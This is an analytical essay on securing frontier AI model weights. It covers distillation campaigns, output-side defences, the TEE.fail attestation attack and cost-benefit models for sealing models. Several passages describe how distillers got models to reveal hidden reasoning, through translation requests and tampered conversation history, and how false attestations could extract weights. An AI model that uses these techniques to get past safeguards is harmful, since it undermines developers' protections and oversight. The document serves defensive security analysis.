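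The agencies' advisory doesn't adequately support their claim about the "core" of the companies' strategy. The agencies were also careless with dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Billions of tokens are also a small share of the trillions that developers use in pre-training, though a better model's answers can be far more useful per token than ordinary web text.

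Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. That response doesn't address whether the Chinese companies did what the Americans describe.

The White House had already set out its position in an April memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to ASIS International, his planned measures include sharing information about attacks with American companies, helping them coordinate and finding ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry China's AI companies much.

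### How much ability a copy gains

Companies and governments have published far more about the number of exchanges than about how much they improve a copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports one measurement from Anthropic's own tests. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while a model trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

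The article doesn't give the copy's score before it was trained on Claude's output, so it is unclear how much of either score came from Claude. If the copy started at 65%, full reasoning added about 15 points and summaries about 7, so summarising removed more than half of the benefit. If it started at 40%, summarising removed only about a fifth. In both cases the thief ends up with a capable model that scores far above random guessing, the level at which Huang and colleagues' copies finished.

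A copy may also gain abilities in subjects that the copied text barely covers. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, apparently because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures, but if it is right, a developer can't keep a dangerous ability from being copied just by refusing questions about it. The copy also lacks Claude's classifiers.

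According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote that distillers can't reproduce a model's full capabilities but can sell something similar for less. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued these abilities may not last as companies get better at stopping distillation. A distiller would then depend on new answers from another developer's model, whereas someone who stole the weights would have the model's full capabilities at once. Securing the weights is therefore valuable even if distillation continues.

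### Defences on the output, and what they cost honest users

Withholding logits is easy and stops the attack on the final layer, but it would hardly have affected the 2026 campaigns, which collected text. It also takes useful tools away from honest customers, including the bias option, which they use to block unwanted words or force a fixed format, and proxy tuning, which uses a sealed model's logits to adapt it from outside. Finlayson and colleagues note that customers can also use logits to detect when a provider has changed a model without telling them. For that reason, they would rather providers left the weakness in place, which seems reasonable because the final layer is worth so little to a thief.

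Another argument for withholding logits is privacy. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that even the top 20 logits can reveal, with better than chance accuracy, details of the input that the user didn't ask about. A hospital that stored logits alongside short diagnostic codes might be storing more about its patients than it realised.

Anthropic hides Claude's reasoning by returning a summary and keeping the original encrypted. Distillers responded with prompts that got Claude to print the original reasoning, for example by asking for a translation. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on those that worked.

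A common trick was to alter the earlier part of a conversation so that Claude would reveal the reasoning that followed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the programming interface now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are unchanged, and returns an error if they aren't. The check applies to every customer on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four slightly older models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

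Some honest developers edit earlier messages too, usually to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools. They now have to rewrite their software or let the interface drop the affected reasoning, which can use many more tokens. Hidden reasoning also makes an answer harder to check, because a doctor who wants to know why a model suggested a drug, for example, would see only a summary.

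SAP-DP adds noise to the logits from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.5. Most of the added numbers are small, but a few are large. If the best token's logit is one point above the runner-up's, the best token is about 2.7 times as likely, and independent noise on the two logits reverses their order about 14% of the time. With a three-point gap, this happens about 0.5% of the time. An honest user would therefore see changed tokens mostly where the model was already unsure, but a long answer would contain many of them.

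An attacker who can repeat a question may be able to average the noise away. If the noise is fresh each time, 100 repetitions reduce the typical error in a logit from 0.71 to 0.07. Huang and colleagues' results also don't show that the noise helped, since SOLID did as well without it. Carlini and colleagues say enough noise would stop their attack on the final layer, but warn that that much noise could make the model less useful.

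The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more targeted version, in which the developer subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers. But the developer will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A hospital that was refused an answer would know to look elsewhere, but it might act on a slightly altered one. Anthropic's practice for Fable was safer in this respect. When its classifiers flagged a request as distillation, the company sent the request to a weaker model and told the user, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*.

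Rate limits work badly against a company with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign averaged about 850 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer's automated tools could plausibly match. Anthropic also says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days and used a network of 5,380 accounts. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit low enough to block traffic at that rate would make the service useless to almost everyone.

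A developer can instead look for many accounts that behave alike, which seems to work best. Anthropic searches for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts, and makes some suspicious users prove their identity. According to 许, it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting an attack. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than one in 1,000 requests, but since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests, so honest customers could be billed for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning the distillers away.

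In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. If the number of exchanges fell by the same percentage, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges.

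Distillers can also switch to other models. Anthropic observed Zhipu give up on distilling Fable's hacking abilities and turn to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, because Zhipu judged their safeguards weaker. A developer also can't easily spot a rival that buys recorded conversations, because they may come from ordinary users.

### Distilling a model on one's own machine

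A developer that secures its model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a disconnected machine can't compare activity across accounts, which was the most effective defence against copying. It can still withhold the model's logits and reasoning, and run a classifier inside the TEE.

The sealed software could limit the total number of answers, but a limit high enough for a large hospital would also be high enough for someone to copy the model. If 2,000 staff each ask 20 questions a day, the limit has to allow 40,000 answers a day, so a thief could collect 51,000 in two days. The software would also have to store the count where the machine's owner couldn't reset it.

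Protected hardware produces answers more slowly than a hosted service, which limits the pace of copying. In Yin and Wang's tests, one protected B300 GPU produced about 4,100 tokens a second with a model of 27 billion weights. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is roughly 355,000 answers a day, so matching Alibaba's 151 million answers would take about 14 months. A customer with 20 such GPUs could do it in three weeks.

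The developer knows who its customer is, whereas on the internet it often doesn't. A signed contract and the threat of a lawsuit probably deter a hospital better than any limit in the software. They would do much less to deter an intruder who had taken over the hospital's network and could query the model as if they worked there.

### TEE.fail and false attestations

Unlike distillation, which produces an imitation, an attack on the hardware can yield the weights themselves. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack on the secure hardware in current Intel and AMD servers. They placed a device costing under $1,000 on the memory bus, which connects a processor to its memory, and used the recorded data to extract attestation keys.

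The processor encrypts what it sends to memory, so the device picked up only scrambled data. But these chips produce the same encrypted result whenever the same data is written to the same place in memory, so an observer can tell when a value repeats. The researchers showed that such repetitions can reveal a secret key.

An attestation key matters more than most secrets because the developer relies on attestation to decide which machines may decrypt its model. Someone with the attestation key can sign a false statement that a customer's machine is running the approved software. The developer then sends that machine the decryption key, and the software actually running there writes the weights to disk.

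Chuang and colleagues also showed that GPU work could run without protection while still passing attestation. This is especially bad for large models. GPU memory is hard to tap because manufacturers build it into the same package as the chip, but an attacker with a false attestation doesn't need to tap it.

The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Intel replied that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is defensible in the cloud, where data centres have guards and the main worry is usually malicious software or a remote intruder. But it is little help to a developer whose customer owns the machine. That customer already has both kinds of access, can work in private for as long as they like, and may own a second machine to practise on.

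Two other attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used devices on the memory bus, but they worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use, so a developer can't avoid this kind of attack by using recent hardware.

A full repair would probably need new chips. Intel's early SGX processors guarded against an observer who watched memory for repeated values, but only within a small protected area. Later designs dropped that defence to cover a server's whole memory, which made it practical to seal a large model.

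Until the chips change, a developer can make the attack less convenient. If the developer accepts attestations from any genuine processor, a thief can buy a machine, extract its key and use the key to impersonate a hospital's server. The developer can prevent this by accepting attestations only from processors it has approved and registered for each customer. It can also keep the server in a locked, tamper-evident cabinet and inspect it. These measures don't stop an owner who attacks the registered machine and doesn't mind being found out later.

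These weaknesses limit how secure both full and partial protection can be, so they aren't a reason to prefer partial protection. SOLID relies on the same attestation to protect its hidden layers, and a thief who obtained those layers would have the whole model, since the rest is already readable.

### What leaks from each arrangement

The three ways of keeping all the weights hidden differ mainly in who can collect answers and who can touch the hardware.

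| | Hosted by the developer | Sealed on the customer's machine | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can collect answers | Any customer, including those behind false accounts | The machine's owner, or an intruder on its network | Staff, or an intruder at the developer |
| Can the developer see copying? | Often | Only if the machine reports back | Yes, on its own systems |
| Final layer from logits | Preventable by changing the interface | Preventable in the sealed software | No outside access |
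| Routes to the exact weights | Theft from the developer or its data centre | The same, plus a physical attack on each installation | Theft from the developer or its data centre |

A hosted model probably leaks more of its behaviour than a sealed one, because so many people can query it, but a sealed model's exact weights are at greater risk. The developer can recover better from a leak of behaviour, by blocking the accounts it finds responsible and changing the interface.

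Restricting access to a hosted model reduces distillation, though perhaps by less than it seems. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which aren't open to the public. But Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which is open to the public, and the NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model. A rival could therefore distill much of the restricted model's knowledge from the public one, except for whatever the classifiers block.

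Outsiders can copy some of an unreleased model's abilities without ever querying it. Anthropic notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for sale. Anyone who copies the smaller model gets some of the larger one's abilities.

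## When securing the whole model is worth its cost

Sealing a whole model is worthwhile if it lowers the expected loss from theft by more than it costs. Written out, full protection pays when

Δp × L > c × B + V

Here Δp is the fall in the probability that someone steals the weights, and L is the developer's loss if that happens. B is the bill for serving the model without protection, c is the extra hardware that protection requires as a fraction of B, and V is the value of the customisation that customers give up. All the terms have to cover the same period, such as the year or so in which the developer expects to sell the model.

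The terms also depend on what the developer would do instead. Sealing removes a lot of risk if the alternative is a readable file on the customer's disk. It removes less if the alternative is SOLID, but it may then also add little or no hardware cost on a GPU with a confidential mode, in which case the choice would depend mostly on V.

### Estimating each term

B and c are the easiest to estimate. The developer already knows B, its serving bill, and could measure c with a trial on its own workload. In published tests, sealed language models needed between about 1.5% and 64% more hardware, depending mostly on the software and the workload.

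A developer can estimate V from what customers pay for tuning elsewhere, or from the sales it loses by not offering it. V could be close to zero if the sealed software can train adapters inside the TEE.

L is harder to estimate. It depends on the future profit that the developer loses because somebody else has the weights, not on the cost of developing the model, which has been spent whether or not anyone steals it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that development cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model. The lost profit could be less than the training cost for a model near retirement, and far more for a new one. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda written mainly by staff of RAND and the security company Irregular, suggests that a leading model's weights could be worth billions.

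Δp is the hardest term to estimate. It helps to split it up:

Δp = t × (v₀ − v₁)

where t is the chance that someone makes a serious attempt, v₀ is their chance of success without the seal and v₁ is their chance with it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody at a customer's site tries to take the model. If they would succeed 90% of the time with a readable file and 30% of the time with a sealed one, sealing lowers the risk by 5% × 60%, or three percentage points.

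Risk also builds up across customers, because one leak is enough. If 20 hospitals each had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking a readable model in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2.0%

No published estimate is precise enough to show whether full protection is worth its cost. The experts RAND interviewed placed each method of theft in a band 20 percentage points wide, but a difference of one or two points often changes the answer. A developer can still calculate how much full protection would have to reduce risk to justify its cost, then judge whether it could plausibly do so.

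### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that serving a model costs $100 million a year, lost customisation is worth $20 million and theft would cost the developer $2 billion.

If protection requires 3.1% more hardware, which is what a 3% drop in throughput implies, the total cost is $23.1 million:

23.1 / 2,000 = 1.2%

The theft risk must therefore fall by about 1.2 percentage points. With 21.1% more hardware, as in one of Mozilla's tests, the cost is $41.1 million and the risk must fall by about 2.1 points. If the seal removed nine-tenths of the 20 hospitals' combined risk, that would justify the lower cost but not the $41.1 million.

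If full protection takes 50 times the hardware, it costs an extra $4.9 billion. It is then never worth the cost, because even if theft were otherwise certain, preventing it would save only $2 billion. This was roughly the situation when researchers began to design partial schemes.

The next table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time. It assumes that the $2 billion reflects a 12-month lead over rivals and that each month of the lead is worth the same amount.

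| Assumption changed | Loss that sealing could prevent | Fall in risk needed with 3.1% more hardware | With 21.1% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Loss is ten times larger | $20 billion | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Loss is ten times smaller | $200 million | 11.6 | 20.6 |
| Rivals catch up in 3 months | $500 million | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Half the value leaks through outputs anyway | $1 billion | 2.3 | 4.1 |
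| Rivals catch up in 3 months and half leaks | $250 million | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Customers can tune inside the TEE | $2 billion | 0.16 | 1.1 |

In the cheaper case, lost customisation makes up $20 million of the $23.1 million cost. A developer in that position would gain far more from adding a tuning program to the sealed software than from cutting the overhead by another percentage point.

If a rival can already get half of the model's commercial value through distillation, stealing the weights costs the developer only the other half. Nobody has measured well what share of the value rivals can get through distillation. Adjusting for both distillation and a short lead over rivals may also count the same loss twice, because some rivals catch up partly by distilling.

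### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much to spend on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that wants to protect a set of information. An attack would succeed with probability v if the firm spent nothing more, and with probability S(z, v) if it spent z. The firm's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

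In their notation, L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb worked this out for two families of curves:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

where α and β describe how much protection the money buys. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. It is often much less. With the first family and β = 1, for instance, it is never more than 25%.

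They reached this result by assuming a single period, a single threat whose probability the firm cannot change, and a firm that cares only about average outcomes. They also assumed that the firm can buy security in small amounts, each a little less effective than the last, with no fixed upfront cost.

That last assumption doesn't suit sealing, which is closer to all or nothing. Suppose the developer in the worked example faces a 5% risk of theft without a seal, which makes its expected loss $100 million, and a seal costing $41.1 million would cut the risk to 1%. The seal would reduce the expected loss by $80 million, yet it costs more than the rule's ceiling of about $37 million. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost raises the share of the expected loss that a firm can sensibly spend. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a plain account of the model, also cites two later papers in which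 the 37% rule fails under other assumptions. The rule is probably more useful for deciding how much to spend on guards and audits than for deciding whether to seal a model.

Gordon and Loeb also found that highly vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. In one of their examples, spending on security is worthwhile only if v is between about 10% and 70%. They describe a firm trying to sell a business unit, where so many people know about the sale that monitoring them all would cost too much. A developer has the same problem if its own staff can copy the weights to a laptop. Sealing the hospital's copy would do little good, because a thief would go to the developer instead.

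Real thieves also respond to defences, which the original model leaves out. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, added an attacker who makes repeated attempts for as long as they expect to profit. If a success is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs k, they give up once the chance of success per attempt falls below

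1 − e^(−k/G)

Ebel and Mitra call the spending that gets the defender to this point the "price of deterrence". In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender 10 units and the first attempt would succeed 75% of the time. Deterrence costs 6.9 units and is the defender's best choice under their formulas. Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, the defender would spend only 1.7 units.

Deterrence works much better against thieves who place a lower value on the weights. If an attempt costs $1 million and a criminal could sell the weights for $10 million, the criminal gives up once the chance of success drops below 9.5%. A state that valued the same weights at $2 billion would keep trying until the chance fell below 0.05%. A seal on current hardware might lower the chance enough to deter the criminal, but almost certainly not enough to deter the state.

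### Which models count as high-value

AI companies' safety frameworks base their security requirements mostly on what a model can do, and very little on what it earns. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter on the companies' safety plans, summarised the main frameworks as they stood before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Google DeepMind recommended security from roughly RAND's SL2 up to SL4, with SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. OpenAI reserved its "Critical" tier for abilities such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or producing a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. It had not yet defined the security such a model would need.

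In its earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic required the ASL-3 standard but anticipated a higher one "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Anthropic scored only 10% in that evaluation for setting quantitative security thresholds. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies to "covered models", but each developer sets the thresholds that determine which models are covered.

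These definitions don't fully match the decision rule. A model that writes excellent advertising copy might earn billions without meeting any of them, and its developer could decide whether to secure the whole model on commercial grounds alone. The theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon could do enormous harm, even if the model earned very little.

A model that can automate AI research has both problems. Thiergart and colleagues argue that states have strong incentives to steal such a model, or to stop a rival from having it, because it could rapidly improve its own successors. The developer's loss from a theft is also much larger than a few months of sales. As that loss grows, a proportionally smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify sealing. If the loss in the worked example rises to $20 billion, the reduction needed is about a tenth of a percentage point.

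This is the best commercial argument for full protection, but it doesn't show that the developer should send the model to customers. Even a sealed copy leaves some risk, r, and selling it makes sense only if

profit from the sale > r × L

If the developer would make a profit of $50 million and a theft would lose it $2 billion, it can accept a remaining risk of theft of up to 2.5%. If the loss would be $20 billion, it can accept only 0.25%, and a model that valuable also attracts more capable thieves. For the most valuable models, it may be sensible for the developer to keep them on its own servers.

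### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

The decision rule counts only the developer's own loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves don't face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy models safely. If H is the harm that a theft would do to everyone else, society gains from sealing when

Δp × (L + H) > c × B + V

Suppose H is $18 billion in the worked example. With 3.1% more hardware, society gains if the risk falls by more than 0.12 percentage points, but the developer gains only if it falls by more than 1.2 points. A seal that lowers the risk by half a point would therefore be well worth it for society, but a profit-seeking developer would not pay for it.

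Economists have long made this argument about cybersecurity in general. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that firms may rationally spend too little because others bear part of the damage. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extends an earlier model and finds that counting harm to others raises the right amount of spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss. With a 5% theft risk and $18 billion of harm, the increase would be at most about $330 million. But Gordon and Loeb explicitly excluded catastrophic losses and national assets from the original model, so the limit is a poor guide to spending on an AI model that could help cause mass casualties.

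Competition widens the gap. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals don't. A rule that binds every developer would remove that disadvantage, which is the main case for regulation. RAND has outlined several ways to do this, including government-enforced standards for developers of high-risk models, a programme that authorises developers to sell to federal agencies, and an industry body that certifies firms.

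Gekker and two of his co-authors recommend such rules and work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and governments. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand that market. The economic argument doesn't depend on their support, though. A regulator would have more trouble with H, because nobody can estimate it with much confidence. A rule based on an inflated estimate could force developers to seal models that pose little danger.

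### What the highest security levels cost a developer

Sealing a model on a customer's machine costs much less than protecting every copy of it against the most capable states. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years, later than the SL5 Task Force's target.

Nevo gives the only rough price. He proposes that the US government build full-scale SL5 data centres with industry, and expects them to need "tens of billions in funding". If a developer expected a $20 billion facility to cut its risk of theft by 20 percentage points, the spending would be justified on commercial grounds only if a theft would lose the developer at least $100 billion. But an ordinary data centre for frontier AI is also very expensive, and Nevo doesn't say how much of the total is for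 security, so the extra cost could be much smaller.

Slower research may cost a developer more than the buildings. The SL5 draft would limit code and data transfers, so researchers would have to wait for approval of any code that touches the weights, and training one model across several data centres might mean synchronising the sites once a day by courier. Staff would also need thorough background checks. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research and put off talented recruits.

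Nobody seems to have measured the slowdown. AI Lab Watch calls SL5 "very costly", mainly because it would delay development, but bases this on impressions from conversations with security specialists. Even a modest delay could outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the worked example, each month of the developer's lead is worth about $167 million, so if isolation made research 10% slower, the developer would lose 1.2 months of progress in a year, worth $200 million. The theft risk would have to fall by another ten percentage points to offset that loss.

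This argument is strong against fully isolating all of a developer's work immediately, but much weaker against sealing a finished model for a hospital, because that barely affects research. Nevo replies that a developer can prepare now and switch the protections on only when a model needs them. Preparation also costs money, but it doesn't slow daily work in the meantime. AI Lab Watch agrees that developers can't wait to prepare, because one that started only when it needed SL5 would probably take at least a couple of years to reach it.

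Purpose-built hardware might eventually lower the cost. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a sealed device of the kind RAND proposed for SL5 should aim to lose less than 10% of performance. A 10% loss means about 11% more hardware, so in the worked example the risk would have to fall by about 1.6 points to justify the cost. They think the complete device is several years away.

### What outsiders lose when they can't see the weights

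Closed models are harder for independent researchers to study. El Feghali and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of closed access, along with the extra work of serving separate public and restricted versions. Researchers who can read the weights can look for signs of tampering, study how the model reaches its answers and test defences that the developer hasn't thought of, while those without the weights can only ask the model questions and judge its replies.

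Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reply in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that openness provides less assurance than people expect. With open-source software, users can read the code, build the program and check that it matches the one they were given. With a language model, they have no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data and training code, because training the same model twice produces different weights and few organisations could afford to try. A malicious developer can also plant hidden behaviour using a handful of training documents, which reviewers are unlikely to find among so many. Meanwhile, open weights help attackers design better attacks.

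This addresses the claim that users can trust an open model because they can inspect it, but not the claim about research. Zingg and colleagues accept that outsiders can run more kinds of test on a model with readable weights. A developer could recover some of that benefit by letting approved researchers run their own tests inside the TEE, with limits on what the tests can output. It could also publish its older models, but neither measure would help a researcher the developer wanted to keep out.

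### Customers who depend on the developer

A customer with readable weights can keep using a model whatever happens to its developer, while other customers depend on the developer and its government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the harm this dependence can cause. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. According to Lawfare, the models came back on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

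Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on hardware they control and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Sealing a model on the customer's premises only partly meets the second recommendation. If the developer has to release a decryption key each time the server starts, the developer can end the service by withholding the key, and a government can order it to. A disconnected machine that stores its key inside the TEE would keep working through a dispute, though it would eventually need updates and repairs.

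Developers also bear some of this cost, because customers will pay less for a product they might lose. If the hospitals in the worked example wanted discounts totalling $30 million to accept that risk, full protection would have to cut the risk of theft by 2.7 percentage points, rather than 1.2, to be worth its cost. A contract that guaranteed continued use of the installed copy might cost the developer much less than the discount. For a service that a country can't do without, such as the defence of its power grid, keeping an open-weight model in reserve still seems wise.

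### Concentration of power, and who restriction delays

If the best models are all sealed, a few companies decide who may use them and on what terms. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and that the cost of training them grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Restricting access could also weaken the people a developer hopes to protect.

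Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this last worry into a model. When a developer withholds a system, well-funded attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute, which they might build, steal, distil or get from another company. If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ per year, its chance of still having none after t years is

e^(−λt)

Publishing the model closes that gap at once, so this expression also measures how much publication helps the group. Commey's baseline uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps the defenders more.

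But low-skilled attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value from publication. Nobody can take the weights back once they are published, either. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that developers should publish. Restricted access, early access for defenders and two kinds of open release each come out best under some assumptions, and the rates are illustrative rather than measured. Commey's model is most useful for showing what somebody would have to measure before claiming that restriction protects the public.

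Concentration also has causes that publishing weights wouldn't remove. Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so only organisations with expensive servers can run it. Zingg and colleagues add that a few companies hold most of the knowledge of how to train such models. Open weights give customers an alternative supplier, which is valuable, but they don't enable many customers to build the next model.

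### When a rival gives its weights away

A developer can gain less from securing its whole model when open-weight models are nearly as good. A thief who could download one of those would get little value from the stolen weights, and the developer would lose fewer sales to the theft. In the worked example, full protection must reduce risk four times as much to be worth its cost when the developer's lead over open-weight models is three months as when it is 12 months.

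The size of the lead depends on the task. British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the best closed models at attacking software, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
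| Simulated attacks completed | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The testers ran the closed models without their outer safeguards, as a thief would, so the comparison is close to the one that matters for theft. In July 2026, someone who stole a leading closed model would have gained a large advantage in hacking over someone who downloaded Kimi K3, but might have gained very little for routine office work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the hacking gap as real but narrowing, so the advantage may already be smaller.

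A developer should therefore estimate its lead separately for each ability that would make the model worth stealing, and repeat the estimate whenever a strong open-weight model comes out. If the developer has lost its lead in ordinary commercial work but still leads in a dangerous skill, securing the whole model may no longer be worth the cost to the developer, even though it still benefits the public.
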